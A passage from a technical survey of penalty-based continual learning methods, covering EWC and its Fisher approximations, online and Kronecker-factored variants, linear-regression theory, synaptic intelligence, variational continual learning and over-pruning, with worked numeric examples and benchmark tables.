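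The exact Fisher and the empirical Fisher can differ greatly. Suppose a classifier has two labels and one weight, the input is 1, and it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. The gradient has size 0.01 for the correct label and 0.99 for the wrong one. This example contributes $0.99\times0.01^2+0.01\times0.99^2=0.0099$ to the exact Fisher. The empirical Fisher uses only the correct label, so its value is 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller.

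Van de Ven trained networks with each version on Split-MNIST and on Split CIFAR-10, which divides the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five tasks. Both tests were task-incremental, with a separate head for each task, and used 30 runs. The table gives each version's final accuracy in per cent at its best $\lambda$.

| Fisher calculation | Split-MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Training time on CIFAR-10, seconds |
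|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all inputs | 99.1 | 84.9 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 inputs | 98.9 | 84.6 | 668 |
| One sampled label per input | 99.1 | 83.8 | 817 |
| Empirical | 99.1 | 83.3 | 817 |
| Empirical, batches of 128 | 99.1 | 83.4 | 667 |
| No penalty | 85.4 | 69.5 | 627 |

Van de Ven concludes that the exact calculation is substantially better on CIFAR-10 and recommends saving time by using fewer inputs. The evidence that it is better is moderate, since the exact version leads the empirical one by 1.6 points, about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are independent. Every version beats using no penalty by at least 13 points.

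The effect on $\lambda$ is much larger. On Split-MNIST, the batched version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. A researcher who copies $\lambda$ from another paper but computes the Fisher differently may therefore test a penalty that is far too weak or too strong, and this may explain some poor published results for EWC.

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, arrives at the empirical Fisher without a posterior. Suppose new training should leave the loss on each old example unchanged. If the weights move by $\Delta$, the loss on example $n$ changes by about $g_n^{\top}\Delta$, where $g_n$ is its gradient. Adding up the squares of these changes gives

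$$\sum_n(g_n^{\top}\Delta)^2=\Delta^{\top}\Bigl(\sum_n g_n g_n^{\top}\Bigr)\Delta,$$

and the matrix in brackets is the empirical Fisher, up to a factor of $N_A$. The derivation also exposes a weakness. An example that the network already classifies confidently has a tiny gradient, so it adds almost nothing to the penalty, yet later training can still make the network forget it. In the example with a probability of 0.99, the exact calculation reduces this problem but does not remove it, since an example at 0.5 would contribute 0.25, about 25 times as much.

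### Double counting from the third task onwards

With two tasks, EWC is a diagonal Laplace approximation with an adjustable strength. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights close to both earlier solutions, using separate penalties centred on $\theta_A^*$ and $\theta_B^*$. Huszár objected that this counts task A twice. Training on task B already penalised moving away from $\theta_A^*$, so $\theta_B^*$ is itself a compromise between the two tasks.

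Suppose a model has one parameter and learns three tasks whose losses all have curvature 1, with minima at 0 for task A and at 1 for tasks B and C. Joint training gives the average, 2/3. EWC reaches 0 after task A and 0.5 after task B. For task C, the original version of EWC adds penalties centred on 0 and 0.5 to a loss centred on 1, so the minimum is $(0+0.5+1)/3=0.5$. This result gives task A a weight of 1/2 and task B only 1/6, although each should have 1/3.

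The remedy is to apply the Laplace approximation to the whole posterior after each task. This leaves one penalty, which is centred on the latest weights and has a stiffness equal to the sum of all the Fisher values so far. In the example, the penalty before task C is centred at 0.5 with a stiffness of 2, which gives $(2\times0.5+1)/3=2/3$, the correct answer. A single penalty also avoids storing a new set of weights and Fisher values for every task.

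Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, adopted this form, added a decay factor and called the result online EWC. After task $i$, the stored Fisher information is

$$F_i^*=\gamma F_{i-1}^*+F_i,\qquad \gamma<1,$$

and the penalty for the next task uses $\gamma F_i^*$. With $\gamma=0.9$, a task ten places back keeps about 35% of its original stiffness. The decay departs from Bayes' rule on purpose. A network of fixed size eventually runs out of room, and Schwarz and colleagues prefer to lose old tasks gradually. They also rescale each task's Fisher matrix, because a network that makes more confident decisions in a task can otherwise get a much stiffer penalty for it.

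The same paper identifies a problem with Huszár's remedy. In a nonlinear network, the Fisher values for task A describe the curvature at $\theta_A^*$, but the single penalty applies them around the weights reached after later training. No term pulls the weights back towards $\theta_A^*$, so the network remembers older tasks less well. Schwarz and colleagues also showed this in an experiment. In a 2018 reply, Kirkpatrick and colleagues defended their version as "empirically valid". Huszár had already pointed out that experiments could easily miss the bias, because researchers who tune a separate $\lambda$ for each task can offset it by giving later tasks more weight.

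Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) compared the single penalty with separate penalties in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*. One test was permuted MNIST, in which each task applies its own fixed random shuffle to the pixels of every digit. Over 50 such tasks, the single penalty kept accuracy higher. On a sequence of five different image datasets, with diagonal Fisher information, separate penalties averaged 83.0% accuracy and the single penalty 82.7%. Huszár is right about what Bayes' rule requires, but the harm from double counting seems to depend on the number of tasks, and it was too small to see over five tasks.

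### What the diagonal loses

Correcting the double count still leaves each weight with a spring of its own. Two weights are enough to show the problem. Task one requires $\theta_1+\theta_2=2$, and training happened to stop at $(1,1)$. Its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1+\theta_2-2)^2$, so the curvature matrix is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Task two requires $\theta_1=2$ and has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1-2)^2$. The point $(2,0)$ satisfies both tasks.

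With the full matrix, the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl((\theta_1-1)+(\theta_2-1)\bigr)^2$, which is the loss of task one in another form. The penalty does not change if $\theta_1$ rises and $\theta_2$ falls by the same amount. Minimising the sum of this penalty and the loss of task two gives $(2,0)$, which has no error on either task.

The diagonal of $H$ is $(1,1)$, so the diagonal penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1-1)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_2-1)^2$. Task two does not involve $\theta_2$, so $\theta_2$ stays at 1, while $\theta_1$ settles at 1.5, halfway between its old value of 1 and task two's target of 2. At $(1.5,1)$, the sum is 2.5, but task one's target is 2, so the network misses both targets by 0.5.

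Tuning the penalty strength $\lambda$ does not help. For any $\lambda$, the diagonal penalty leaves $\theta_2$ at 1 and gives an error of $1/(1+\lambda)$ on task one and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on task two. The two errors add up to 1, so a larger $\lambda$ only moves error from the old task to the new one. This trade-off between stability and plasticity comes entirely from the diagonal approximation here.

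In this example, the diagonal penalty is also identical to L2 regularisation, a plain penalty that holds every weight equally. In general the two differ. In the original experiments on permuted MNIST, an L2 penalty strong enough to protect the first task left too little freedom to learn the second, while EWC protected the first and learned the second. However, *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) cites three later experimental papers, from 2018 to 2023, in which plain penalties performed about as well as Fisher-weighted ones.

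### Keeping the correlations within a layer

A full matrix is out of reach for a large network, but there is a compromise between it and the diagonal. Ritter and colleagues ignore interactions between layers and keep an approximation of those within each layer. A layer multiplies its inputs $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce outputs $h=Wa$. For one example, the curvature with respect to two weights of the layer is

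$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial W_{ij}\,\partial W_{kl}}=a_j\,a_l\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_k}.$$

The layer's curvature factors into a part that depends on the inputs and a part that depends on the outputs. It is the Kronecker product $aa^{\top}\otimes\mathcal{H}$, where $\mathcal{H}$ holds the second derivatives with respect to $h$. The Kronecker product of two small matrices is the large matrix made by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other.

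For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the full curvature matrix has 100 million entries, while the two factors have 10,000 each. The factorisation is exact for a single example. Over a whole dataset, the method averages each factor separately and multiplies the averages, which is exact only if the factors are uncorrelated. In the two-weight example, $a=(1,1)$ and $\mathcal{H}=1$, so the Kronecker product equals the full matrix and the penalty leads to the solution $(2,0)$.

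On the 50 permuted MNIST tasks, the Kronecker-factored penalty kept average accuracy above 90% in a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, almost matching joint training. The diagonal penalty did not balance the first and latest tasks as well at any value of $\lambda$. On the five image datasets, average accuracy was 85.4% with the Kronecker-factored penalty and 82.7% with the diagonal one. Most of the gain came on the last two datasets, street-view digits and CIFAR-10, where the diagonal penalty had restricted learning. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 53.8% with the diagonal penalty to 59.1% with the Kronecker-factored one. Replacing the diagonal approximation made much more difference here than replacing separate penalties with a single one, as the two-weight example would suggest.

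These networks were small, and the five-dataset test gave each task its own output layer. Researchers have since applied diagonal and Kronecker-factored penalties when fine-tuning small sets of weights in larger models, as in *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024).

### Proofs for linear regression

In linear regression a quadratic penalty can be exact, because the squared error is itself a quadratic function of the weights. Let $Q(w)$ be the total loss on all old tasks, $\hat w$ a minimum of it, and $A$ its Hessian. Then for every $w$,

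$$Q(w)=Q(\hat w)+\tfrac{1}{2}(w-\hat w)^{\top}A\,(w-\hat w).$$

The new loss plus this penalty therefore equals the loss on all tasks together, up to a constant. Minimising it gives the joint solution, and the step can be repeated for each new task. This requires the full matrix $A$ and the correct penalty strength. For noise of variance 1, $A$ is the sum of the old tasks' Fisher matrices, each summed over that task's examples.

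Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, prove how well this works when the data are noisy. They assume that the same true weights generated every task and that the tasks' covariance matrices commute, meaning that all the matrices share one set of principal directions. Along direction $j$, let $\gamma_j^{(t)}$ be the variance of the inputs in task $t$, $n_t$ the number of examples, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $e_j$ the squared error of the starting weights. With the best possible penalty matrix, the expected squared error of the weights along that direction is

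$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2/e_j+\gamma_j^{(1)}n_1+\dots+\gamma_j^{(t)}n_t}.$$

Every task adds to the denominator, so the error never rises and there is no forgetting. Joint training without a penalty has the same error except for the term $\sigma^2/e_j$, which becomes negligible as data accumulate. The best matrix is the sum of the old covariance matrices, weighted by sample size, plus a small term that depends on the unknown true weights. Dropping that term gives a practical version, which for tasks of equal size is online EWC with $\gamma=1$ and the full Fisher matrix.

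Plain penalties do worse in this theory. Suppose task one contains much information about the first weight and little about the second, and task two the reverse. A good penalty would be strong on the first weight and weak on the second, but a plain penalty has the same strength for both. Zhao and colleagues prove that even at the best strength, its error can be any number of times larger than that of the best matrix penalty. With no penalty, a network with more weights than examples fits the noise in the latest task exactly, so its error has a lower limit that more data from earlier tasks cannot reduce.

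In simulations with 20 tasks, 150 examples per task and 200 weights, the Fisher-weighted penalty approached the performance of joint training. The plain penalty also improved with each task when the input distribution stayed the same, but stopped improving when it varied. The sampled covariance matrices did not commute, so the method seems to tolerate some violation of the assumption that they do.

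Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, object that the commuting assumption removes the forgetting that occurs when tasks constrain overlapping but different directions, and leaves noise as the only source of harm. The two-weight example is a case of what it excludes, since the matrices of those two tasks do not commute. Levinstein and colleagues therefore allow any inputs, but assume that there is no noise and that one setting of the weights solves every task. The tasks come in random order from a fixed collection, and the measure is the expected loss over the whole collection after $k$ rounds of training. They study only plain penalties:

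- Without a penalty, the best known bound that does not depend on the number of weights falls as $1/k^{1/4}$.
- With a fixed penalty whose strength grows with the logarithm of the planned number of rounds, the bound falls as $\log k/k$.
- With a penalty that increases from round to round, it falls as $1/k$, which no method can beat in the worst case.

In a sequence of 100 rounds, the increasing schedule ends about 50 times stronger than it began, but its advantage over a fixed penalty is small. With constants included and in the same units, the upper bounds on the loss are 0.23 for the fixed penalty and 0.20 for the increasing one. After 10,000 rounds they are 0.0046 and 0.0020. Levinstein and colleagues leave open whether training without a penalty could do equally well. With noisy labels, *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* finds that the best fixed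 strength grows almost in proportion to the number of tasks, much faster than logarithmically.

A Bayesian penalty also grows stronger over time, but it does so because the learner accumulates evidence, with each task adding its Fisher information to the total. If all tasks seen so far share a solution, a penalty with the full Fisher matrix has zero loss on them, like the ideal learner of Peng and colleagues, but it has to store up to $d^2$ numbers for $d$ weights. By contrast, a plain penalty leaves a loss of order $1/k$ on some collections of tasks, whatever its schedule.

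Both papers also show that stopping training early has much the same effect as a penalty. A baseline network trained without a penalty, but for only a few steps on each task, may therefore be partly protected against forgetting, which makes baselines harder to compare.

The guarantee for the full Fisher matrix does not carry over to classification. In *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023) prove it for regression and give a counterexample for a linear classifier. The first task has two examples at right angles. Their Fisher matrix is proportional to the identity, so even the full penalty treats all directions equally, and the classifier forgets. In regression, the solutions to a task form a line or a flat surface, and the penalty is zero along it. A classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary, so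 its solutions fill a region that no quadratic function can describe. The regression proofs are therefore good evidence that correlations between weights matter, but weak evidence about how these methods perform on the classification benchmarks most researchers use.

### How Bayesian is a tuned penalty?

In all these derivations, Bayes' rule fixes the strength of the penalty, but the corresponding value of $\lambda$ depends on whether the software sums or averages the new loss and the Fisher information over examples. If it sums both, the Bayesian value is $\lambda=1$. If it averages only the Fisher information, the value is $N_A$, the old sample size. If it averages both, the value is $N_A/N_B$, where $N_B$ is the new sample size. With 12,000 examples per task, the same penalty could therefore have $\lambda=1$ or $\lambda=12{,}000$, so the value of 400 that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used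 for Atari games does not by itself show a large departure from Bayes' rule. The derivation also applies only loosely there, because their loss was an error in predicted future reward, not the negative log-likelihood of a fixed dataset.

Ritter and colleagues scale their method so that $\lambda = 1$ is the natural value, and they use the best $\lambda$ to test the approximation. On permuted MNIST with Kronecker factors, the best value was 3. At 1 the network gradually forgot the first task, and at 100 it remembered that task perfectly but could not learn new ones well. A value of 3 treats each old example as if the network had seen it three times. They conclude that their Kronecker-factored Gaussian was somewhat too wide, and the diagonal one more so.

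They needed stronger penalties than before when they split MNIST into digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, with ten shared outputs, and they searched penalty strengths up to a million. The Kronecker-factored version needed a weaker penalty than the diagonal one, which supports their interpretation that a better approximation needs less correction.

A large $\lambda$ undermines the claim that the Gaussian represents uncertainty. Multiplying its precision by 10,000 makes it 100 times narrower in every direction, so a value chosen to prevent forgetting may leave a distribution that is far too narrow. The Bayesian derivation then justifies only the relative strength of the penalty in different directions. Some researchers regard $\lambda$ as a form of tempering, which means deliberately sharpening or flattening a posterior, but this does not determine which value to use.

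Choosing the value is also a problem. Ritter and colleagues picked the settings with the best validation accuracy across all tasks at the end of training. This is common in research, but it uses data from every task, so some of a tuned penalty's performance may come from information the method is not supposed to use.

### Synaptic intelligence and the Fisher information

If the relative stiffness of the springs does most of the work, a method that finds similar values without Bayes' rule should perform similarly. Synaptic intelligence, which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli proposed in 2017, provides a test. It estimates how much each weight contributed to the fall in the loss while the network was learning a task. At every training step, it multiplies the gradient for weight $i$ by the change in that weight, and it adds up the results:

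$$\omega_i=-\sum_t\frac{\partial L(t)}{\partial\theta_i}\,\bigl(\theta_i(t+1)-\theta_i(t)\bigr).$$

It then divides $\omega_i$ by the square of the total distance the weight moved, plus a small constant, and uses the result as the strength of the quadratic penalty on changing that weight. The derivation does not use a posterior.

Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, shows that gradient noise biases the usual implementation. Training uses small random batches, so each gradient is the true gradient $g$ plus noise $s$. The same batch determines both the gradient and the step, so with simple gradient descent and a step size of 1, their product is $(g+s)^2$. Its average is $g^2$ plus the variance of the noise, when it should be $g^2$ alone. In Benzing's measurements on permuted MNIST, this bias was five to six times larger than the quantity the method was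 meant to estimate.

The noise variance is close to an average squared gradient, which is the definition of the empirical Fisher. The original experiments used the optimiser Adam, which divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The sum is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher information.

Benzing then tested the two parts separately. One version removed the bias by using independent batches for the gradient and the step, and another kept only the bias. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on ten permuted MNIST tasks and on six task-incremental tasks made from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

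| Source of the penalty weights | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-10/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic intelligence | 97.2 | 74.4 |
| Bias only | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| Bias removed | 96.3 | 72.5 |
| Square root of the Fisher information | 97.1 | 73.5 |
| Fisher information (EWC) | 97.1 | 73.1 |

The bias alone did as well as the full method or slightly better, and removing it made results worse. Benzing also predicted that larger batches, which have less noise, would make synaptic intelligence perform worse. With batches of 2,048, its accuracy on the CIFAR tasks fell to 70.0%, while a version that estimated the square root of the Fisher information directly stayed at 74.4%. Because these experiments changed the proposed cause, they are stronger evidence than a correlation between the two measures would be. However, the version without the bias lost only one or two points, so the original idea may also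 contribute.

Benzing found the same connection for memory aware synapses, another method devised without Bayesian reasoning. It penalises changes to each weight according to how sensitive the network's output is to that weight. These sensitivities correlated with the square root of the Fisher information at about 0.9 on permuted MNIST and almost perfectly on the CIFAR tasks.

So synaptic intelligence and EWC seem to work largely because both protect the weights to which the old predictions were most sensitive. This weakens the case for a specifically Bayesian explanation, since Bayes' rule justifies using the Fisher information but not its square root. If one weight has 10,000 times the Fisher information of another, EWC penalises changes to it 10,000 times as strongly, while the square root penalises them only 100 times as strongly. Yet accuracy in the table hardly changes.

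However, the methods do not always perform equally well. On Ritter and colleagues' five image datasets, synaptic intelligence averaged 77.2% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for the diagonal online penalty. Synaptic intelligence reached higher accuracy on the last dataset (57.6% against 53.8%) but retained less on the first (87.3% against 96.5%).

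## Penalties built from a distribution over weights or functions

Variational continual learning (VCL) trains a distribution over the weights, so each weight has a mean and a variance from the start, whereas elastic weight consolidation (EWC) trains one setting of the weights and afterwards measures the curvature around it. *Variational Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2017) presented the method as more automatic than earlier penalties, because Bayes' rule sets the strength of the penalty and leaves no $\lambda$ to tune.

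### The variational objective

Let $q_{t-1}$ be the distribution that the learner fitted after task $t-1$. Bayes' rule would multiply it by the likelihood of the new data and rescale the product by a constant $Z_t$ so that it integrates to one. For a neural network the result has no simple formula, so VCL searches a simple family of distributions for the member $q$ with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

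$$\mathrm{KL}\left(q\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{1}{Z_t}\,q_{t-1}\,p(D_t\mid\theta)\right)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_{t-1})-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\left[\log p(D_t\mid\theta)\right]+\log Z_t.$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so it does not affect the choice of $q$. The first term penalises moving away from the old distribution, and the second is the usual training loss, averaged over weights drawn from $q$.

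Nguyen and colleagues use mean-field Gaussians, which give each weight its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The penalty is then a sum with one term per weight:

$$\log\frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+(\mu_{\text{new}}-\mu_{\text{old}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{old}}^2}-\frac{1}{2}.$$

The part of the penalty that depends on the means is quadratic, as in EWC, and equals the squared change in each mean divided by $2\sigma_{\text{old}}^2$. Suppose a weight ended the old task with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. Moving the mean to 0.8 without changing the standard deviation adds $0.3^2/(2\times0.1^2)=4.5$ to the penalty. The penalty is on the same scale as the log-likelihood, so the move lowers the total loss only if it makes the new labels more than $e^{4.5}\approx90$ times as probable. If the old standard deviation had been 1, the same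 move would add only 0.045, and making the new labels 5% more probable would be enough.

Changing the standard deviation also adds a penalty. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.81, while halving it adds 0.32, so losing certainty is penalised more than gaining it.

VCL is exact for a single weight with a quadratic loss. In the earlier example, the old weight is at 0 with stiffness 9, and the new loss has curvature 1 and its minimum at 1. VCL moves the mean to 0.1, as before, and raises the precision from 9 to 10.

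In the earlier example with two correlated weights, mean-field VCL ends at $(1.5,1)$, the same wrong answer as the diagonal penalty, because its distribution can't represent the correlation.

The recursion follows from Bayes' rule, and the objective follows from choosing to fit a simple family by minimising this divergence. The mean-field family is chosen to reduce computation. The learner also has to estimate the averaged loss from random samples of the weights, and the optimiser may stop before it reaches the best $q$. Nguyen and colleagues feared that such errors would accumulate from task to task until the network forgot the early tasks.

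### What a coreset adds

Their safeguard is a coreset. Bayes' rule allows the learner to separate the stored examples $C_t$ from all the other data so far:

$$p(\theta\mid D_1,\dots,D_t)\;\propto\;p(\theta\mid\text{all data outside }C_t)\;p(C_t\mid\theta).$$

In their Split-MNIST experiment, with about 12,000 training images per task, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside 40 images from the first task, either at random or with an algorithm that spreads them out across the input space.
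2. Update the distribution on the remaining images.
3. Before testing, make a copy of this distribution and update the copy on the stored images. Use the copy for predictions.
4. Discard the copy, and start the second task from the distribution in step 2.

If an image later leaves the coreset, the learner includes it in the next regular update. Adel points out that this way, no example counts twice in the posterior.

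If every update were exact, the coreset would make no difference, because the final posterior would not depend on when the learner sees the stored images. Any benefit comes from repairing approximation errors with a final round of training on the stored images. This is close to replay, so the accuracy of VCL with a coreset does not measure the effect of the penalty alone.

Bayes' rule also doesn't specify which examples to store. *Black-box Coreset Variational Inference* (2022) optimises the stored points and their weights, which together form the coreset. On a small artificial sequence of three tasks, with 10 to 20 stored points, the method reset the network's distribution at each new task, so information about earlier tasks had to come from the coreset.

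### From VCL to elastic weight consolidation

Even on a single task, variational inference with a simple family often gives poor accuracy, and practitioners have found that multiplying the divergence by a factor $\beta$ below 1 improves accuracy. *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* (Loo, Swaroop and Turner, 2020) applies the same change to VCL. This is equivalent to counting every new example $1/\beta$ times. With $\beta=0.1$, each example counts ten times, and where the data dominate the prior, the fitted distribution is about a third as wide as with $\beta=1$.

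The change also connects VCL to EWC. For one weight, the best precision after task $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_{t-1}^2}+\frac{\bar h_t}{\beta},$$

where $\bar h_t$ is the curvature of the new loss, averaged over weights drawn from $q_t$. At the next task, the objective multiplies the quadratic penalty by $\beta$, which cancels the $\beta$ in the denominator:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\frac{(\mu_{t+1}-\mu_t)^2}{\sigma_t^2}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\bar h_1+\dots+\bar h_t+\frac{\beta}{\sigma_0^2}\right)(\mu_{t+1}-\mu_t)^2.$$

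As $\beta$ approaches zero, the distribution collapses to a point, the average curvature becomes the curvature at that point, and the term from the original prior vanishes. If the Fisher information approximates the curvature well and the tasks have equal numbers of examples, the result is online EWC with $\lambda=1$. The penalty remains in this limit, but predictions no longer average over different networks.

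A loss of $\theta^4$ shows how the two methods differ. Its curvature is zero at $\theta = 0$, but it is steep further out. The table gives the results of fitting a Gaussian to it, starting from a prior with mean 0 and variance 1.

| $\beta$ | Fitted variance | Average curvature | Stiffness of the next penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (VCL) | 0.25 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.087 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.028 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
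| Limit of 0 (online EWC) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

EWC would not penalise changes to this weight, although moving it to 2 raises the old loss from 0 to 16. VCL samples weights away from the centre, so its curvature estimate includes the steeper parts of the loss. If the loss instead had a sharp dip at the centre and was flat around it, averaging over the samples would lower the curvature estimate. The best value of $\beta$ depends on the shape of the loss, and Loo and colleagues chose 0.05 to 0.2 because those values worked best in their experiments.

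Small values of $\beta$ also make optimisation hard. On a logistic regression with three parameters, training took 1.7 minutes at $\beta=1$ and 17 minutes at $\beta=0.0001$, and shorter runs gave completely different parameters. Loo and colleagues think this difficulty is why their method sometimes does worse than online EWC, even though online EWC is a limiting case of their method.

The limit gives $\lambda=1$, but according to Loo and colleagues, EWC usually works best with $\lambda$ between 10 and 1,000. They explain the larger values through tempering. Raising a Gaussian to the power $\lambda$ divides its variance by $\lambda$, which strengthens the pull towards its mean. If only the old distribution were tempered, the effect would compound. With $\lambda=10$, the first task would be weighted by 10 during the second task and by 100 during the third. They therefore temper both distributions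 in the divergence, so that $\lambda$ cancels everywhere except in the quadratic term, where it has the same role as in EWC.

This version also strengthened the pull of the original prior, which reduced accuracy, so they applied $\lambda$ only to the part of the precision that comes from data. This restriction has an empirical justification but not a Bayesian one. The generalised method has two settings to tune, $\beta$ and $\lambda$, so it loses the main practical advantage that Nguyen and colleagues claimed for VCL.

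### Over-pruning

Mean-field networks also tend to switch off many of their own units, which researchers call over-pruning. Consider a hidden unit with 100 incoming weights, each with a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If training narrows each weight to a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence is at least 1.8 per weight, or about 180 for the unit. Unless the unit improves the log-likelihood by a similar amount, the objective favours switching it off. Loo and colleagues describe how this happens:

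1. The incoming weights return to their broad prior, which removes their cost.
2. Random draws of these weights now add noise to the unit's output and make predictions worse.
3. The unit's bias, a constant added to its input, becomes strongly negative. The activation function then outputs zero and blocks the noise.

For a single task this may do little harm. In continual learning, the bias acquires a small variance, because raising it would bring the noise back, and that variance becomes part of the prior for the next task. If the bias is −3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, moving it back to zero incurs a penalty of $3^2/(2\times0.05^2)=1{,}800$. The penalty then protects a weight that encodes no knowledge of the old task, and later tasks can't use the unit, a problem that a larger $\lambda$ makes worse.

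Over-pruning seems to be worse in larger networks. Trippe and Turner reported in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018) that it increases with the number of surplus weights, so smaller models often perform better. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) proves a related result for the limit of infinitely many hidden units, where the divergence pulls every output weight towards zero. The true posterior behaves quite differently, so the problem comes from the mean-field approximation, not Bayes' rule.

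Loo and colleagues counter over-pruning with FiLM layers, which give each task its own scale $\gamma_i$ and shift $b_i$ for every hidden unit. A unit with activation $h_i$ then passes on

$$h_i'=\gamma_i h_i+b_i.$$

The objective does not penalise these numbers, so the way to switch off a unit with the smallest penalty is to set its scale to zero for the current task. The shared weights and bias can then return to their prior, and the next task can use the unit again with its own scale. A network with two hidden layers of 256 units needs 1,024 extra numbers per task.

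Plots of individual units fit this explanation. The biases of inactive units clustered at negative values without FiLM layers and returned to the prior when FiLM layers were added. FiLM layers also raised accuracy by over 10 points on average for the two variational methods and by about 2 points for online EWC. The gains varied a lot between benchmarks, but the larger average gain for the variational methods is what one would expect if FiLM layers mainly fix a fault in those methods. However, FiLM layers change the architecture, and the model must be told which task it is performing at test time.

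### Uncertainty as a learning rate

In *Uncertainty-guided Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks*, Ebrahimi, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2019) instead use the variances to set learning rates. They train a mean-field network and, after each task, set the learning rate for each weight's mean in proportion to that weight's standard deviation. With a base rate of 0.1, a weight with standard deviation 0.5 gets a rate of 0.05, and one with standard deviation 0.05 gets a rate of 0.005.

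This method is much less Bayesian than it looks, because the prior remains a fixed mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero and the old posterior never becomes the new prior. Of the scaling rules tested, the one with the highest accuracy and least forgetting adapts the learning rate for the means but not for the variances. Another variant freezes the weights with the largest ratio of mean to standard deviation and saves a mask for each task.

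Unlike a penalty, a low learning rate delays a change without moving the point where training settles. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and the new loss has curvature 1 and its minimum at 1. Plain gradient descent covers 99% of the distance to the minimum in about 90 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, and in about 920 steps at 0.005. With a low learning rate alone, how much the network retains therefore depends on how long the new training lasts.

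Natural-gradient methods do derive a step size from the distribution, because they measure a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than how much it changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$. For the mean of a Gaussian, this multiplies the ordinary gradient by the variance $\sigma^2$, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues multiply it by $\sigma$. Other researchers had already combined natural gradients with VCL in 2018 and 2019, but only on small networks.

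A more recent optimiser, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), makes the calculation cheap enough for large models. It draws a random setting of the weights $w$ and computes the ordinary gradient $g$ there. As *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) explains, it then estimates the curvature for each weight as

$$\hat h=g\,\frac{w-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

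For a Gaussian, the average of $\hat h$ is exactly the average curvature. For example, both equal $12\sigma^2$ when the loss is $\theta^4$. The method needs one extra multiplication per weight, so it takes about as much computation as Adam. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) reports that it successfully trained the language model GPT-2 and an ImageNet image classifier in almost the same time as a standard optimiser.

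*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) says that natural-gradient methods have optimised the variational objective more successfully than plain gradient descent. But in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a competing method, IVON, one such natural-gradient method, diverged in 14 of 20 runs on a network with only 83 weights, even after an exhaustive search for good settings. None of these results concerns forgetting. Better optimisers remove a practical obstacle to using VCL on large networks, but they do not restore the correlations that a mean-field Gaussian omits.

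### Distance between weights and distance between functions

All the penalties so far measure changes in the weights, although users only care about changes in predictions. The two can differ greatly. For example, the earlier network with output $w_1w_2x$ was trained to make $w_1w_2=1$ and stopped at $(1,1)$. Moving its weights to $(4,1/4)$ changes no predictions, but the smaller move to $(1.5,1.5)$ changes the output from $x$ to $2.25x$.

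A plain squared-distance penalty is 9.6 for the harmless move and 0.5 for the harmful one. Using the full curvature matrix still penalises the harmless move more. That penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, is 2.5 for the harmless move and 0.5 for the harmful one. Real networks also have many different weight settings that give the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves every prediction the same.

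Rudner, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning via Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference*, write Bayes' rule for the function $f$ that the network computes:

$$p(f\mid D_1,\dots,D_t)\;\propto\;p(D_t\mid f)\;p(f\mid D_1,\dots,D_{t-1}).$$

An exact learner would make the same predictions whether it applied Bayes' rule to the weights or to the functions they produce. The choice matters only because practical methods use approximations, and an approximation that is poor for weights may be adequate for predictions. But a function has a value at every possible input, so a functional method requires choosing the inputs at which to compare the old and new networks.

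### FROMP

The simplest way to keep a network's outputs from changing on old tasks is to store some old inputs and penalise the squared change in its outputs on them. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, credit this method to Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording. Their own method, FROMP, also accounts for how certain the old network was about each output and how the outputs are related.

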